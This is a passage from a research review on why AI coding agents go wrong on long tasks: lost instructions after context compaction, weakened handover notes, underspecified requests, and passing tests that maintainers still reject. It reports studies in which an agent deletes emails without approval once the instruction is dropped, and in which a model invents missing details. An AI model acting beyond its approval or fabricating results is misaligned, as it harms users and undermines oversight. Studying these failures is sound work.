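In the default setup, however, the agent starts with only a readme file and a list of files, not the whole million-token codebase, and searches for what it needs. The scaffold begins compressing inactive files once the context window is 40% full. The scores come from formulas that reward, for example, using a variety of tools and keeping names consistent, and they don't directly measure whether the finished software works. One component, meant to measure whether the agent refers correctly to earlier parts of the conversation, was only 0.32 to 0.37 for every model.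 So the study suggests that agents can navigate large codebases without reading everything, but they could still lose track of what they have read.

### What compaction leaves out

Whether the developer's instruction survives compaction depends partly on where she wrote it. The scaffold described in *FrogNano* (2026), a paper on training a small coding agent, keeps the original request word for word and summarizes everything after it. Each compaction shrinks the history by 90 to 96%. An instruction in the first message therefore survives, but one she added an hour later survives only if the summary includes it. Other scaffolds summarize the first message too.

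Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Lost in Context Compaction* that an agent can violate an instruction when the summary omits it. They asked an agent running on the open model gpt-oss-120b to go through an inbox and suggest emails to delete, adding "don't act until I tell you to". When the history passed 100,000 tokens, the scaffold compacted it, and a scripted message such as "continue" followed. The agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction and made unapproved deletions in 30 of 100 afterwards.

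The instruction survived in 25 of the 100 sessions. According to the reported counts, the agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the instruction was gone (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where it survived (8%). Repeating the instruction in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. The summary may explain the remaining 13, because in at least one session it described the job as deleting promotional and spam emails rather than suggesting deletions. The 100 sessions combine 20 random seeds with five versions of the follow-up message, so they provide less evidence than 100 independent trials would.

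In a larger test, Wang, Zhang and colleagues inserted 15 instructions into long histories and found that, on average, 17% appeared in the summaries. Retention was around 90% for some histories of 10,000 tokens and fell as they got longer. Some of the histories were unrelated conversations joined together, so a summarizer might reasonably drop an instruction from the first conversation as out of date. That can't explain the results for 126 instructions taken from real software issues and paired with unbroken coding runs. No summarizer kept more than 28.6% of them.

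Those summarizers were mostly open models. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) used stronger ones, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on tasks that run for hours. OpenCode, an open-source scaffold, compacted the history at thresholds ranging from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. The GPT models went through 15 to 28 compactions per run at the lowest threshold and two or fewer at the highest.

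Scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed with the timing of compaction. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller context window, did worse when compaction came early on PaperBench, where agents reproduce research papers. It scored 0.38 with the earliest compaction and about 0.60 with compaction at 260,000 tokens or later. The tests covered only three papers, with two runs per setting, so they could have missed smaller effects.

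Compaction preserved the rules of the task less well than the scores. In ProgramBench, an agent has to rebuild a program and may not copy the original, use the internet or wrap the existing code. The first summary omitted about one of these three rules on average, and by the tenth compaction about two were missing. In real sessions with users, compaction dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone roughly six times as often as it dropped descriptions of what to build.

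Salle and colleagues explain the difference by where the information is stored. An agent can reread its own code to check its progress, but a rule that exists only in the conversation is lost once the summary omits it. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) supports this. In its runs, the history grew before each successive compaction in all three kinds of task, yet performance fell in search tasks and improved in coding tasks. A coding agent saves its results in files, while much of what an agent learns from a search exists only in the conversation.

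So the invoice export could work and pass every test but still depend on the module the team is about to retire. The agent would find no sign of the developer's instruction in the half-finished code. It might even conclude that it should use the old module, because the module is still there and other features use it.

A summary can also misrepresent how far the work has got. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) tested this by returning agents to the final decision of a run and changing only the history they saw. With the full history, they ended the task in 66.6% of samples. With a limit of about 2,000 tokens, they ended it in 44.6% when given a summary and 77.2% when given just the most recent messages. The experiment shows that the summary changed the decision, but not whether it left out progress, distorted it, or reported it correctly without the agents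 using it.

### Handing the work to a new session or another agent

Suppose the developer closes the session in the evening and starts a new one the next morning. In the new session, the agent reads a progress note: "CSV writer finished. Next: add the date filter." The note is accurate but doesn't mention the reporting module. The same kind of omission can happen within an hour if the agent delegates part of the job to a second agent with the request "write the query that collects the invoices".

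A handover note can weaken an instruction while still mentioning its subject. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) passed a firm restriction from one agent to the next, either directly or in a reworded note. One kind of note put a plan or deadline before the restriction, and another left the required approval for someone later in the chain. A separate model judged that information had been lost in 28.3% of the 120 handovers with each kind of note, and in none of the 120 direct handovers. For example, "Don't build on the reporting module" could become "consider the planned retirement of the reporting module", which makes the restriction sound like one factor among several.

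Putting the whole history in an agent's prompt isn't always best. In *AgentBaton* (2026), one model took over another's run after 30% or 75% of the work, and received the earlier history either in its prompt or as a log file it could consult. When a stronger model took over from a cheaper one, the log file generally worked at least as well and usually cost much less. When a cheaper model took over from GLM 5.3 or Kimi K3, having the history in the prompt usually gave better results. Stronger models may be better at working out what to look up, though *AgentBaton* suggests that the cheaper model benefits from seeing the other model's reasoning.

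### Remedies and their costs

Zeng and colleagues compared several remedies on the same office tasks, with 128,000 tokens of data.

| Remedy | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 21.3% | 10.7% |
| Deleting old tool results | 40.0% | 24.0% | 12.0% |
| Compaction | 36.0% | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Showing how much context is left | 41.3% | 33.3% | 4.0% |
| Notes in memory files | 44.0% | 30.7% | 8.0% |
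| Processing tool results in code | 49.3% | 30.7% | 24.0% |

With 75 tasks at each length, a difference of five percentage points is about four tasks, so the smaller gains may be due to chance. Compaction also increased DeepSeek-V3.2's average run from 191,000 to 1,476,000 tokens, while the model completed only two more of the 75 tasks.

The last remedy keeps bulky material out of the context window. The agent writes a short program that goes through every page of a catalogue and returns only the products it needs. This also removes many steps at which the agent could make a mistake, so memory doesn't account for all of the gain.

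Anthropic measured a 29% improvement on an internal search evaluation from deleting old tool results alone, according to Salle and colleagues. That is much larger than the gains for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash in the table, which are under three points. The tasks differ, and outsiders can't check an internal evaluation, so 29% is a poor guide to what another user should expect.

Notes in files survive compaction and the end of a session, but they help only if the agent writes down the right things and rereads them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues automated both steps for standing instructions, using a separate component that extracts the user's instructions and adds them to the context after every compaction. The component preserved over 90% of the instructions, and models that could either follow or break an instruction followed it 93 to 96% of the time. The developer can get some of the same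 protection by putting her sentence in a file that the scaffold loads with every prompt.

Another option is to save the complete history and let the agent search it. *You don't need long context* (2026) points out that repeated compaction loses more each time, because each new summary is partly a summary of the last one, and that a searchable record would avoid this. But when Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file before each compaction, scores didn't improve, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on PaperBench fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. A searchable record is most useful when the agent knows what it is missing, and an agent that no longer knows there was a rule about the reporting module has no reason to search for one.

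Starting a fresh session removes the clutter of the old one, but also loses anything the handover note omits. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) recommends writing the note for a session that will have "none of this conversation". The note should list the finished work with evidence, the remaining work in order, and the approaches the user has rejected, so that the new session doesn't propose them again. To test the note, the user starts a clean session with only the note and sees what the agent has to ask. The advice is sensible, but it isn't backed by measurements.

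*Handoff Debt* (2026), a study of coding agents that take over interrupted tasks, includes a sample handover that separates facts recorded by the software, such as the changed files and the last test result, from the previous agent's account. The next agent can then treat the account with more caution. But the shortened sample in the paper has no line for the user's standing instructions, which the next agent can't recover from the code.

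Dividing the work among separate agents keeps each context short, but each division adds a handover. When Zeng and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's own agent scaffold, which offers subagents and compaction, its success rate fell from 34.0% to 26.7%. In some runs it launched many subagents to collect quiz and assignment details without giving them the tools they needed. It then had to start again with much of its context used up, and eventually invented some of the details. This was one model from late 2025 on unfamiliar tasks, and a model with more training in delegation might do better.

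### Signs in the log

Qiu and colleagues found that conversations of more than about 12 turns increasingly contained redundant actions, such as rereading files and repeating failed tool calls. They don't report how often this happened. Rereads and repeated calls are easy to spot in a log, but they don't prove that the agent has lost information.

Rereading a file is often reasonable, because the file may have changed or the agent may want to check it before an edit. After compaction, an agent also rereads to recover what the summary left out. Zeng and colleagues attribute the frequent tool calls of Claude Opus 4.5 partly to this kind of recovery, since its smaller context window had cut off earlier results. Rereading is a stronger sign of a problem when the file hasn't changed and its full text is still in the prompt, because the agent then either isn't using that text or doesn't trust it.

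An agent may repeat a failed call because the error message is no longer in its prompt. If the message is still there, the cause may be self-conditioning, or the agent may simply lack a better idea. Retrying can also be reasonable when a server is briefly unavailable. In the study by Chung and colleagues, 44% of GPT-4.1's runs ended in a loop at the step limit. The agents usually failed to escape their loops, even though their prompts included their previous actions and advice on breaking out. The share of loops also didn't clearly rise or fall with the length of the history, which would be surprising if lost information were the main cause.

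Breaking an early instruction is stronger evidence, especially if the agent had followed it for hours. But *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a task may fail after compaction for unrelated reasons. The agent may have found that it couldn't finish without the reporting module, or decided that a later request took priority. It may have mentioned such a reason in its messages around that point.

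A rerun can provide better evidence than the log. The developer restores the code to its state just before the mistake, then runs the agent several times with the prompt it had at that point and several times with her sentence added. If the agent uses the reporting module in most of the first set and avoids it in most of the second, the missing sentence explains the mistake. If it still uses the module in the second set, keeping her sentence in the summary wouldn't have been enough to prevent the mistake.

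## Finding what the request leaves unsaid

An agent can follow every instruction and still build the wrong thing, because the prompts left out information it needed. Some of that information is project knowledge, which is what people who work on the code know about it, such as its conventions, its history and the reasons for its odd parts. The prompts can also leave out intentions, meaning what the requester wants and what she would reject. Kwa and colleagues give an example of both. Someone who maintains a software package remembers past bugs well enough to guess the cause of a new one, and knows the code well enough to find it. She also knows whether her organization would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair. Her memory of past bugs is project knowledge, while the organization's preference is closer to an intention, because two teams with identical code could want different repairs.

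The distinction matters because the agent has to look for the answers in different places.

| What the invoice export request leaves open | Kind | Where the agent could find out |
|---|---|---|
| How the product names files that customers download | Project knowledge | The existing code |
| Whether the reporting module has a future | Project knowledge | The team's plans, or a colleague |
| Which file format to use | Intention | The developer |
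| Whether any employee of the customer may download invoices | Intention, unless existing permissions settle it | The code first, then the developer |

### Three choices and thirty

Both gaps tend to grow as tasks get longer, although a long task with a numerical target may leave little unspecified. To fix the one-cent error, the agent has to know how one function should round. To build the export, it has to know the team's conventions for permissions, file storage and the user interface, and design many things that don't exist yet.

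Suppose the bug fix contains 3 choices that the request doesn't settle and the export contains 30. If the agent has a 95% chance of guessing each choice right in either job, and the guesses are independent, its chance of getting them all right is 86% (0.95³) for the bug fix and 21% (0.95³⁰) for the export.

The calculation wrongly treats the choices as independent and equally hard. Many of them depend on the same question. If the agent realizes that the customers' accountants will use the export, it will probably get the format, the columns and the date range right together. When errors share a cause, they are concentrated in fewer jobs, so more jobs have no errors at all. Suppose the agent understands the purpose of half its jobs and guesses right 99% of the time on those, but misunderstands the other half and guesses right 91% of the time. The average is still 95%, but it gets all 30 choices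 right in 40% of jobs rather than 21%.

One choice can also settle or create others. Choosing a spreadsheet over a PDF, for example, means the agent no longer has to choose a page layout but does have to choose a column order. So the number of open choices depends on which ones the agent has already made.

In practice, it matters most that some choices are harder to guess than others. Suppose the agent has a 99% chance of guessing each of 27 of the 30 choices correctly, and a 50% chance for each of the other three. It gets all 30 right in about 10% of jobs. If the developer specifies those three, the figure rises to 76%. She doesn't need to specify all 30, as long as she or the agent can identify the three that are hard to guess.

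A job can also succeed despite a wrong guess. The developer may accept a column order she wouldn't have chosen, or change it in a minute. Her chance of getting an acceptable result is therefore higher than the 21% chance of getting one that matches all her preferences.

### What outsiders don't know about a codebase

The outside contractors who worked on METR's own code took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. The ratio was largest for the issue the maintainers found easiest, writing simple comments in ten Python files. According to Kwa and colleagues, maintainers did this in less than five minutes. A contractor took 93 minutes and scored 0.75, and AI models failed in all 30 runs. Typing the comments should take anyone about the same time, so the contractor presumably spent most of the extra hour and a half working out what to write.

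Contractors often didn't know the tools and techniques in the codebase, and asked questions such as "what is DVC?" (a program for tracking versions of data). The models knew the tools but struggled with the wider context of a real codebase. They did consistently add a missing folder-creation step to a data pipeline, but that repair depends much less on knowing the rest of the project.

Outsiders also disagreed about what counts as a good solution. Contractors and maintainers both scored finished work as if reviewing it for inclusion in the code. The maintainers' scores correlated at 88 to 91%, and the contractors' at only 50 to 60%.

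The comparison used a small set of issues, and its newest model was o1, from 2024. A current agent can read far more of a codebase before it starts. It can learn from the code how the team names its files, but a plan to retire a module next month may not appear anywhere in the code.

A new employee has the same problem at first but gradually picks up the missing knowledge. Kwa and colleagues note that junior engineers often need several weeks before they contribute much, and suggest that an AI system able to work on month-long tasks could acquire context in the same way. An agent that starts each session without any record of earlier ones has to acquire that context again every time.

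### Whether instruction files help

Many teams put project knowledge in a file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that the scaffold loads at the start of every session. *Agent READMEs* (2025), a study of such files, describes them as a long-term memory that saves developers from explaining the same rules each time. The files typically cover the architecture, test commands and coding conventions. One bioinformatics library's file has only 21 lines.

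In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether instruction files help agents complete tasks. They collected 138 bug fixes and new features from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had written such files. Four combinations of model and scaffold attempted each task without a file, with the developers' file, and with a file the agent itself had generated from the code. They also tested generated files on 300 tasks from better-known projects.

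The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points on average, a difference that could easily be chance. Generated files lowered it by 2 points on the same tasks and by half a point on the better-known projects, which could also be chance. Generated files increased costs by 20 to 23%, and the developers' files by up to 19%.

The agents did follow the instructions in the files. They used uv, a Python tool, an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains much of the extra cost. Codebase overviews, which are commonly recommended, didn't help agents reach the relevant files sooner.

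However, the files had little chance to supply missing knowledge in this experiment. Many of the original task descriptions were too vague to test, so a language model rewrote all of them with detailed specifications. The tests were also meant to accept any solution that fits the description, so an agent could pass while ignoring the team's conventions, even though a maintainer might reject its work. The results show that a general instruction file adds little to a complete request, but they don't show what it adds to an incomplete one like "Let customers export their invoices."

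*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also found no detectable gain in correctness in three Python projects, though the study was too small to rule out a gain of less than 10 to 15 percentage points. One way of supplying the context reduced how often agents ran the full test suite unnecessarily, so instruction files can save work as well as add it.

Gloaguen and colleagues advise against generated files for now, and recommend that developers write down only requirements missing from the project's other documentation. A file generated from the code can contain only what an agent could find there anyway, so a requirement like "Don't build on the reporting module" has to come from a person.

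### Removing details from a request

To measure the effect of missing details, researchers take a task that agents can do, delete part of the description and let some agents ask about it. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) did this with 500 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software repairs. GPT-4o rewrote each issue as a summary meant to be too abstract for a coding agent to solve. One group of agents received the full issue, and another received only the summary. A third group received the summary, was told to ask questions, and could put them to a simulated user who had the full issue.

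All six models did significantly better when they asked than when they guessed, with a relative improvement of up to 74%, but none did as well as with the full issue. Claude Sonnet 4 came closest, reaching 89% of its full-detail success rate. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 reached up to 80% of theirs, DeepSeek-v2 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%. Even an agent that knows it must ask does worse than it would with the full details from the start, perhaps partly because details that arrive over several turns are harder to use.

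These summaries are vaguer than most real requests. Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared them with real issues that people had written too vaguely, and found that the real ones contained more error messages, code and file references. A developer therefore can't use the size of the drop to predict how much her own omissions will lower performance.

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed details more selectively from longer tasks. A language model divided each request into pieces of information, then deleted one or two that seemed important and hard to guess. The tasks came from three benchmarks: MCP-Atlas, which requires agents to combine outside tools; SWE-Bench Pro, which contains repairs in large codebases; and TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work at a software company. The table shows how often at least one of three runs succeeded, so the success rate on the first attempt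 would be lower.

| Benchmark and model | Full request | Details missing | Missing, but agent may ask | Runs in which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| MCP-Atlas, Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 | 88% | 69% | 91% | 81% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 79% | 79% | 11% |
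| SWE-Bench Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 93% | 69% | 73% | 12% |
| TheAgentCompany, Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% | 32% | 39% | 48% |
| TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.2 | 62% | 34% | 40% | 87% |

The drop from the first column to the second is partly a result of how Pu and colleagues built the benchmark. They selected original tasks that the models could already do, ran trials on each shortened request, and chose requests to get a fixed mix of results. In half of the MCP-Atlas requests, for example, every trial had failed. The gain from asking is more informative, although the simulated user always knew the missing details and answered at once. GPT-5.2's 91% doesn't mean that asking beats a full request, because some original tasks have more than one shortened version.

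The kind of missing detail also mattered. On MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 37% of requests that lacked a constraint, such as a threshold or a time limit, 42% of those that lacked part of the goal, and 92% of those that lacked background, such as the meaning of a jargon term. Although the last figure seems to come from only 12 requests, the results suggest that agents can often work out missing background themselves but need to be told the constraints.

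### More gaps, and longer tasks

The MCP-Atlas results also give a rough check on whether the effects of missing details multiply. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 60.5% of requests with one detail removed. If a second gap did the same damage independently, it should succeed on about 37% of those with two removed, and its actual rate was 38.7%. GPT-5.2 succeeded on 44.7% with one detail removed and 40.3% with two, well above the predicted 20%. The other three models also beat the prediction. A second gap therefore usually reduced success less than the first, which fits the argument about shared causes. This is weak evidence, though, because the two groups contain different tasks, and Pu and colleagues selected them by outcome.

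Claude Opus 4.5 gained 13 percentage points from asking questions when a request lacked one detail and 42 when it lacked two. If longer jobs do leave more details unstated, asking should help most on those jobs.

This evidence doesn't show that unstated intentions cause most of the decline in success on longer tasks. *InteractiveWorld* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found a steep decline without removing any details. The study tested models as assistants in smart glasses that guide a simulated person through everyday tasks, such as clearing up a laboratory or cooking for guests with allergies. It measured a task's length by the number of actions in a reference solution.

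Wang and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each of eight models on each of six kinds of task, and success fell as tasks got longer on 45 of the 48 curves. Overall, the success rate dropped by 43 percentage points from the shortest tasks to the longest, with a 95% interval of 29 to 58. Depending on the model, 70 to 86% of failures began when the assistant misread the scene or lost track of what had happened, so unstated intentions can account for little of this decline. They call the result provisional, partly because they reconstructed some of the task lengths from saved records, and note that longer tasks may also involve more searching or stricter safety rules.

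### When an agent should ask

A question from the agent interrupts the user and holds up the work until she answers. Asking many questions also makes her trust the agent less. Pu and colleagues conclude that an agent should ask when the expected value of the answer outweighs these drawbacks, though they don't quantify the drawbacks.

To decide roughly whether to ask, the agent can multiply the time a wrong guess would take the developer by its probability, then compare the result with the time she would need to answer. Suppose she needs five minutes to answer a question, and the agent has a 30% chance of guessing the file format wrong. If a wrong format would take her an hour of reviewing and explaining, guessing takes 18 minutes on average, so the agent should ask. For a button label, which she can change in two minutes, guessing with the same chance of error takes 36 seconds on average,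 so the agent should pick one.

Pu and colleagues tested whether agents respond to how much a question burdens the user. They described the user to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in different ways and counted its questions over 300 runs on MCP-Atlas. The last column shows how much higher its average score for partial progress was than when it could not ask questions.

| Description of the user | Questions asked | Gain in score, percentage points |
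|---|---|---|
| Busy executive | 124 | 16.7 |
| None (original prompt) | 186 | 23.3 |
| Working on other tasks but available | 241 | 23.8 |
| Sitting with the agent, waiting to help | 266 | 25.6 |

The agent asked the busy executive less than half as many questions and still got about two-thirds of the largest gain. Going from 186 questions to 266 added only 2.3 points, which could be chance. The agent also asked more often when the missing detail was essential, so it could partly tell which gaps mattered.

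Before asking, the agent should check whether it can find the answer itself. Vijayvargiya and colleagues observed that the Claude Sonnet models explored the code first, then asked about what they couldn't find there. Claude Sonnet 4 asked roughly four questions per issue and Qwen 3 Coder roughly six, yet the two learned nearly the same amount. DeepSeek-v2 tended to ask immediately, often about implementation details that a typical user wouldn't know. Claude Sonnet 3.5 asked a more useful question about which method failed on a certain kind of input, something the person reporting the bug would have seen.

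Stronger models also seem to depend less on users for project knowledge. The simulated user knew which files needed changing. Claude Haiku 3.5 solved 37% of issues when it got this information and 25% when it didn't, while Claude Sonnet 4 solved 67% and 61%. The models chose when to ask, so the two groups of issues may differ in difficulty.

The best time to ask is usually before the agent has built much on a guess. But on a task that takes a day, some questions can't come up at the start. The agent may not learn that one customer has 200,000 invoices until it looks at the data, and until then it has no reason to ask whether the developer would accept an export that arrives by email an hour later.

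Agents could also learn which questions are worth asking. *Asking What Matters* (2026) measures how much each type of information contributes to success on software tasks, and uses the results to design training for a single round of questions. It also considers whether the user can answer. A developer who is asked about something they have never thought about may only guess.

### Why models miss open choices

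An agent can judge whether a question is worth asking only if it notices that there is something to ask. Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested whether agents notice by giving them either a full issue or a summary and letting them ask questions. A neutral prompt told agents to ask if critical details were missing, and a stronger one told them that success depended on doing so. The table shows how often agents failed to ask when given a summary, and how often they asked when given a full issue, which needed no questions.

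| Model | Missed, neutral prompt | Needless, neutral prompt | Missed, strong prompt | Needless, strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Only Claude Sonnet 4 became more accurate in both respects with the stronger prompt. Llama 3.1 asked about nearly everything, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked. The test counted only questions in the first three turns, so it would have missed questions from an agent that explored the code for longer first. The models also date from 2025 or earlier.

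Newer models still vary a great deal in how often they ask questions. In tests by Pu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 73% of its runs on MCP-Atlas but in only 11% on the software repairs in SWE-Bench Pro. It may have had less reason to ask about the repairs, because it succeeded at them more often than any other model when none could ask. The repairs may also resemble its training tasks, which have a complete description, automatic tests and nobody to ask. Vijayvargiya and colleagues suspect something similar of Qwen 3 Coder. It often went straight to work even when they told it that the user had hidden details, so they had to add a separate phase in which it could only ask questions.

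A wrong guess about what the developer wants also produces no error message. Kwa and colleagues describe a task in which agents knew that a file on their computer documented an interface, but typically guessed the commands and opened the file only when a guess failed. Guessing works fairly well for project knowledge, because the computer rejects a command that doesn't exist. But if the agent chooses PDF when the developer wanted a spreadsheet, the code runs and nothing prompts the agent to reconsider.

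Models do look for information when it is obviously missing. Some of the assistants in *InteractiveWorld* asked the person to turn a package over so they could read the label. An unstated preference is less obvious, and a model can act on its own expectations without considering alternatives. When asked for the tallest building in the world in 1972, GPT-4o once searched only for buildings completed that year, while o1-preview understood the question as most people would.

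Pu and colleagues found that replacing a detail in a request with a vague phrase such as "the file" often led agents to confidently make a wrong assumption, whereas deleting the detail sometimes made them notice that something was missing. The developer's request to export "their invoices" has the same weakness, because it sounds complete but leaves unclear whether to include drafts and cancelled invoices.

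An agent's confident assumption is sometimes right. In one shortened issue about two-digit years, Qwen 3 Coder treated the existing rule as wrong, based on internet standards from its training, and replaced it with one that turned out to be correct. Its explanation would have sounded just as sure if the project had required a different rule, so the developer can't use an agent's confidence to identify its guesses.

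Asking for a plan first may reveal some of these choices. When Pu and colleagues made GPT-5.2 write an explicit plan on office tasks, it asked more questions than with any other method. It did somewhat better on the requests where missing details had caused every trial to fail. Across all requests, though, the simplest method completed the most tasks.

### Whether the requester is to blame

Much of the evidence in this section may reflect a fault in the request rather than the agent, because a person given the same incomplete text might also fail. Vijayvargiya and colleagues define an underspecified issue as one that lacks information an expert would need to solve it. If their shortened issues meet that definition, experts would also do worse on them than on the full issues. METR's contractors also struggled when they lacked the maintainers' knowledge.

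But the requester often can't write a complete request. To specify 30 choices, the developer would have to know they exist, and she'll discover some only when she sees the finished export. Writing everything down can also take more time than it saves. METR's maintainers needed less than five minutes to add comments to ten files, and could easily have spent longer explaining to an outsider what to write.

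The objection also doesn't explain why agents fail to ask. With the neutral prompt, the agents were allowed to ask and had a simulated user who could answer, yet Claude Sonnet 4 missed 44% of the incomplete issues. A human colleague who received a one-sentence summary of a bug would probably ask which function it concerned. We can't tell from these experiments how large the difference between agents and people is, because neither *Ambig-SWE* nor *LHAW* compares agents with people who received the same shortened requests. A fair comparison would give both groups the same text, code and access to the requester, then count missed gaps and needless questions as well as successes.

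The developer's one-line request for a day's work will probably need a second round whoever does it, so she can predict how the first attempt will go without deciding who is at fault. To diagnose a failed attempt, she can rerun the agent as she would for a lost instruction, but from the start and with the missing detail added to the original request. She can also show the original request to an engineer from another team and see whether he asks about the detail or makes the same wrong guess.

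## Judging results that automatic tests cannot settle

An agent that has all the information it needs may still produce work that passes every test but that the person who asked for it can't use. This hardly matters for the one-cent invoice bug, because the developer mainly wants the failing test to pass. For the invoice export, tests can check that the file opens and the totals match, but they can't easily check whether the documentation makes sense, whether another developer could maintain the code, or whether the export fits the rest of the product.

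Suppose the agent writes a new check for who may download invoices when the product already has one. Both checks apply the same rules today, so every test passes. When the team changes the rules next year, it updates the old check but overlooks the agent's, which then lets the wrong people download invoices. A ten-line function has less room for such faults, and someone can rewrite it in minutes. A day's work touches more of the existing code, and later work will build on what the agent wrote. A first attempt can therefore count as a success on a benchmark but need another round of work in practice.

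### Test scores and human review of the same work

METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) compares automatic tests with human review. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects. Each had taken the projects' maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. METR first ran the tests that came with the original human solutions, which the agent hadn't seen. Its staff then reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand to judge whether a maintainer could merge them (add them to the project) without substantial further work.

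The agent passed the tests in 38% of its runs, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. None of the 15 reviewed submissions was ready to merge. The table shows how many had each kind of problem.

| Problem | 11 submissions that failed the tests | 4 submissions that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
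| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other faults in code quality | 64% | 50% |

Except for the one in the first row, the problems were about as common in submissions that passed the tests as in those that failed. Passing therefore revealed little about the rest of the work. Every submission had at least three of the five problems, so fixing one wouldn't have been enough.

METR's staff compared each submission with the human solution and made a rough guess at how long a person would need to make it mergeable. The average was 42 minutes for all submissions and 26 minutes for those that had passed the tests. A maintainer had taken about three times as long as those 26 minutes to do the whole task.

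Only four of the rejected submissions had passed the tests, so the result is less decisive than it sounds. Even if half of all submissions that pass the tests were good enough to merge, four in a row would be rejected one time in sixteen. Both projects also have high standards for documentation and testing, so a small company might have accepted some of the work.

### What maintainers accepted

In March, METR (2026) published a larger study in which maintainers did the reviewing themselves. It used issues from SWE-bench Verified, which draws on 12 open-source Python projects. Four active maintainers from three of the projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests (proposed code changes) covering 95 issues. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and the maintainers didn't know who or what had written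 each change.

Of the 296 pull requests, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The other 31 were a check on whether the tests reject good work. Among them, the maintainers found valid work for only one of 27 issues.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes written by people, all of which the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR treats 68% as the highest score one can expect from such a review and divides the models' acceptance rates by it. After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below their test scores, and the maintainers would not have merged about half of the work that had passed the tests.

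Before the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Since 56% of the models' attempts passed the tests, the maintainers must have accepted about 21% of all attempts. That is a little under 40% of the attempts that passed, compared with 68% for people.

METR points out that the comparison is unequal. The human changes were finished versions, usually revised after feedback, whereas each model had one attempt. METR did not test how many human first drafts the maintainers would have accepted. The review was lenient on the models in other ways, because METR removed leftover debugging files from their work and told the maintainers to overlook a lack of proper tests.

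Maintainers rejected changes mainly because they didn't solve the problem, broke other code, or had low-quality code, such as code that was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Maintainers accepted Claude Opus 4's changes hardly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many more of Opus 4's failures were due to code quality alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly on quality. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 issues and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, but GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse.

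These issues are small. The human solutions changed about 17 lines on average, compared with over 500 in the August study, so tests and reviewers can disagree even on short work. Whether they disagree more often on longer work is less clear. Reviewers found none of the four passing submissions acceptable in the August study and nearly 40% acceptable in the March study. This is consistent with more disagreement on longer work, but the studies also used different models, projects and reviewers. A better study would have the same reviewers judge the same models' work at several lengths.

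It is also unclear whether the gap is growing. The models' test scores rose about 10 points a year faster than their adjusted acceptance rates, but counting only models that were the best available at release cuts the difference to 4 points, with a very large margin of error. METR calls this evidence weak. The newest model studied dates from September 2025, so current agents may do better.

### Tasks that have no test at all

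Tests cover part of the work in a pull request, but for its November update, METR added tasks in which success is almost entirely a matter of judgement. The results here come from Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review.

In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had already used a set of rated conceptual arguments to test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September, according to METR (2026). The philosophy task may use the same material.

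Designing an evaluation is more like the invoice export than the one-cent bug. A design can be complete, clear and free of errors and still measure something nobody needs to know. People may notice its faults only after they have built the evaluation and run models on it.

Models are improving at designing evaluations. Newsroom America reports that METR rates some newer models, including Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". This seems to conflict with the finding that no design was useful, unless the bar is set lower than usefulness. The summary doesn't give scores, the number of designs or a human result on the design task. It therefore supports the claim that models are weak at designing evaluations, but not an estimate of how far they trail a human researcher.

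METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. People must score each new model's work, and their standards may change in the meantime.

### Practice on work that a program can check

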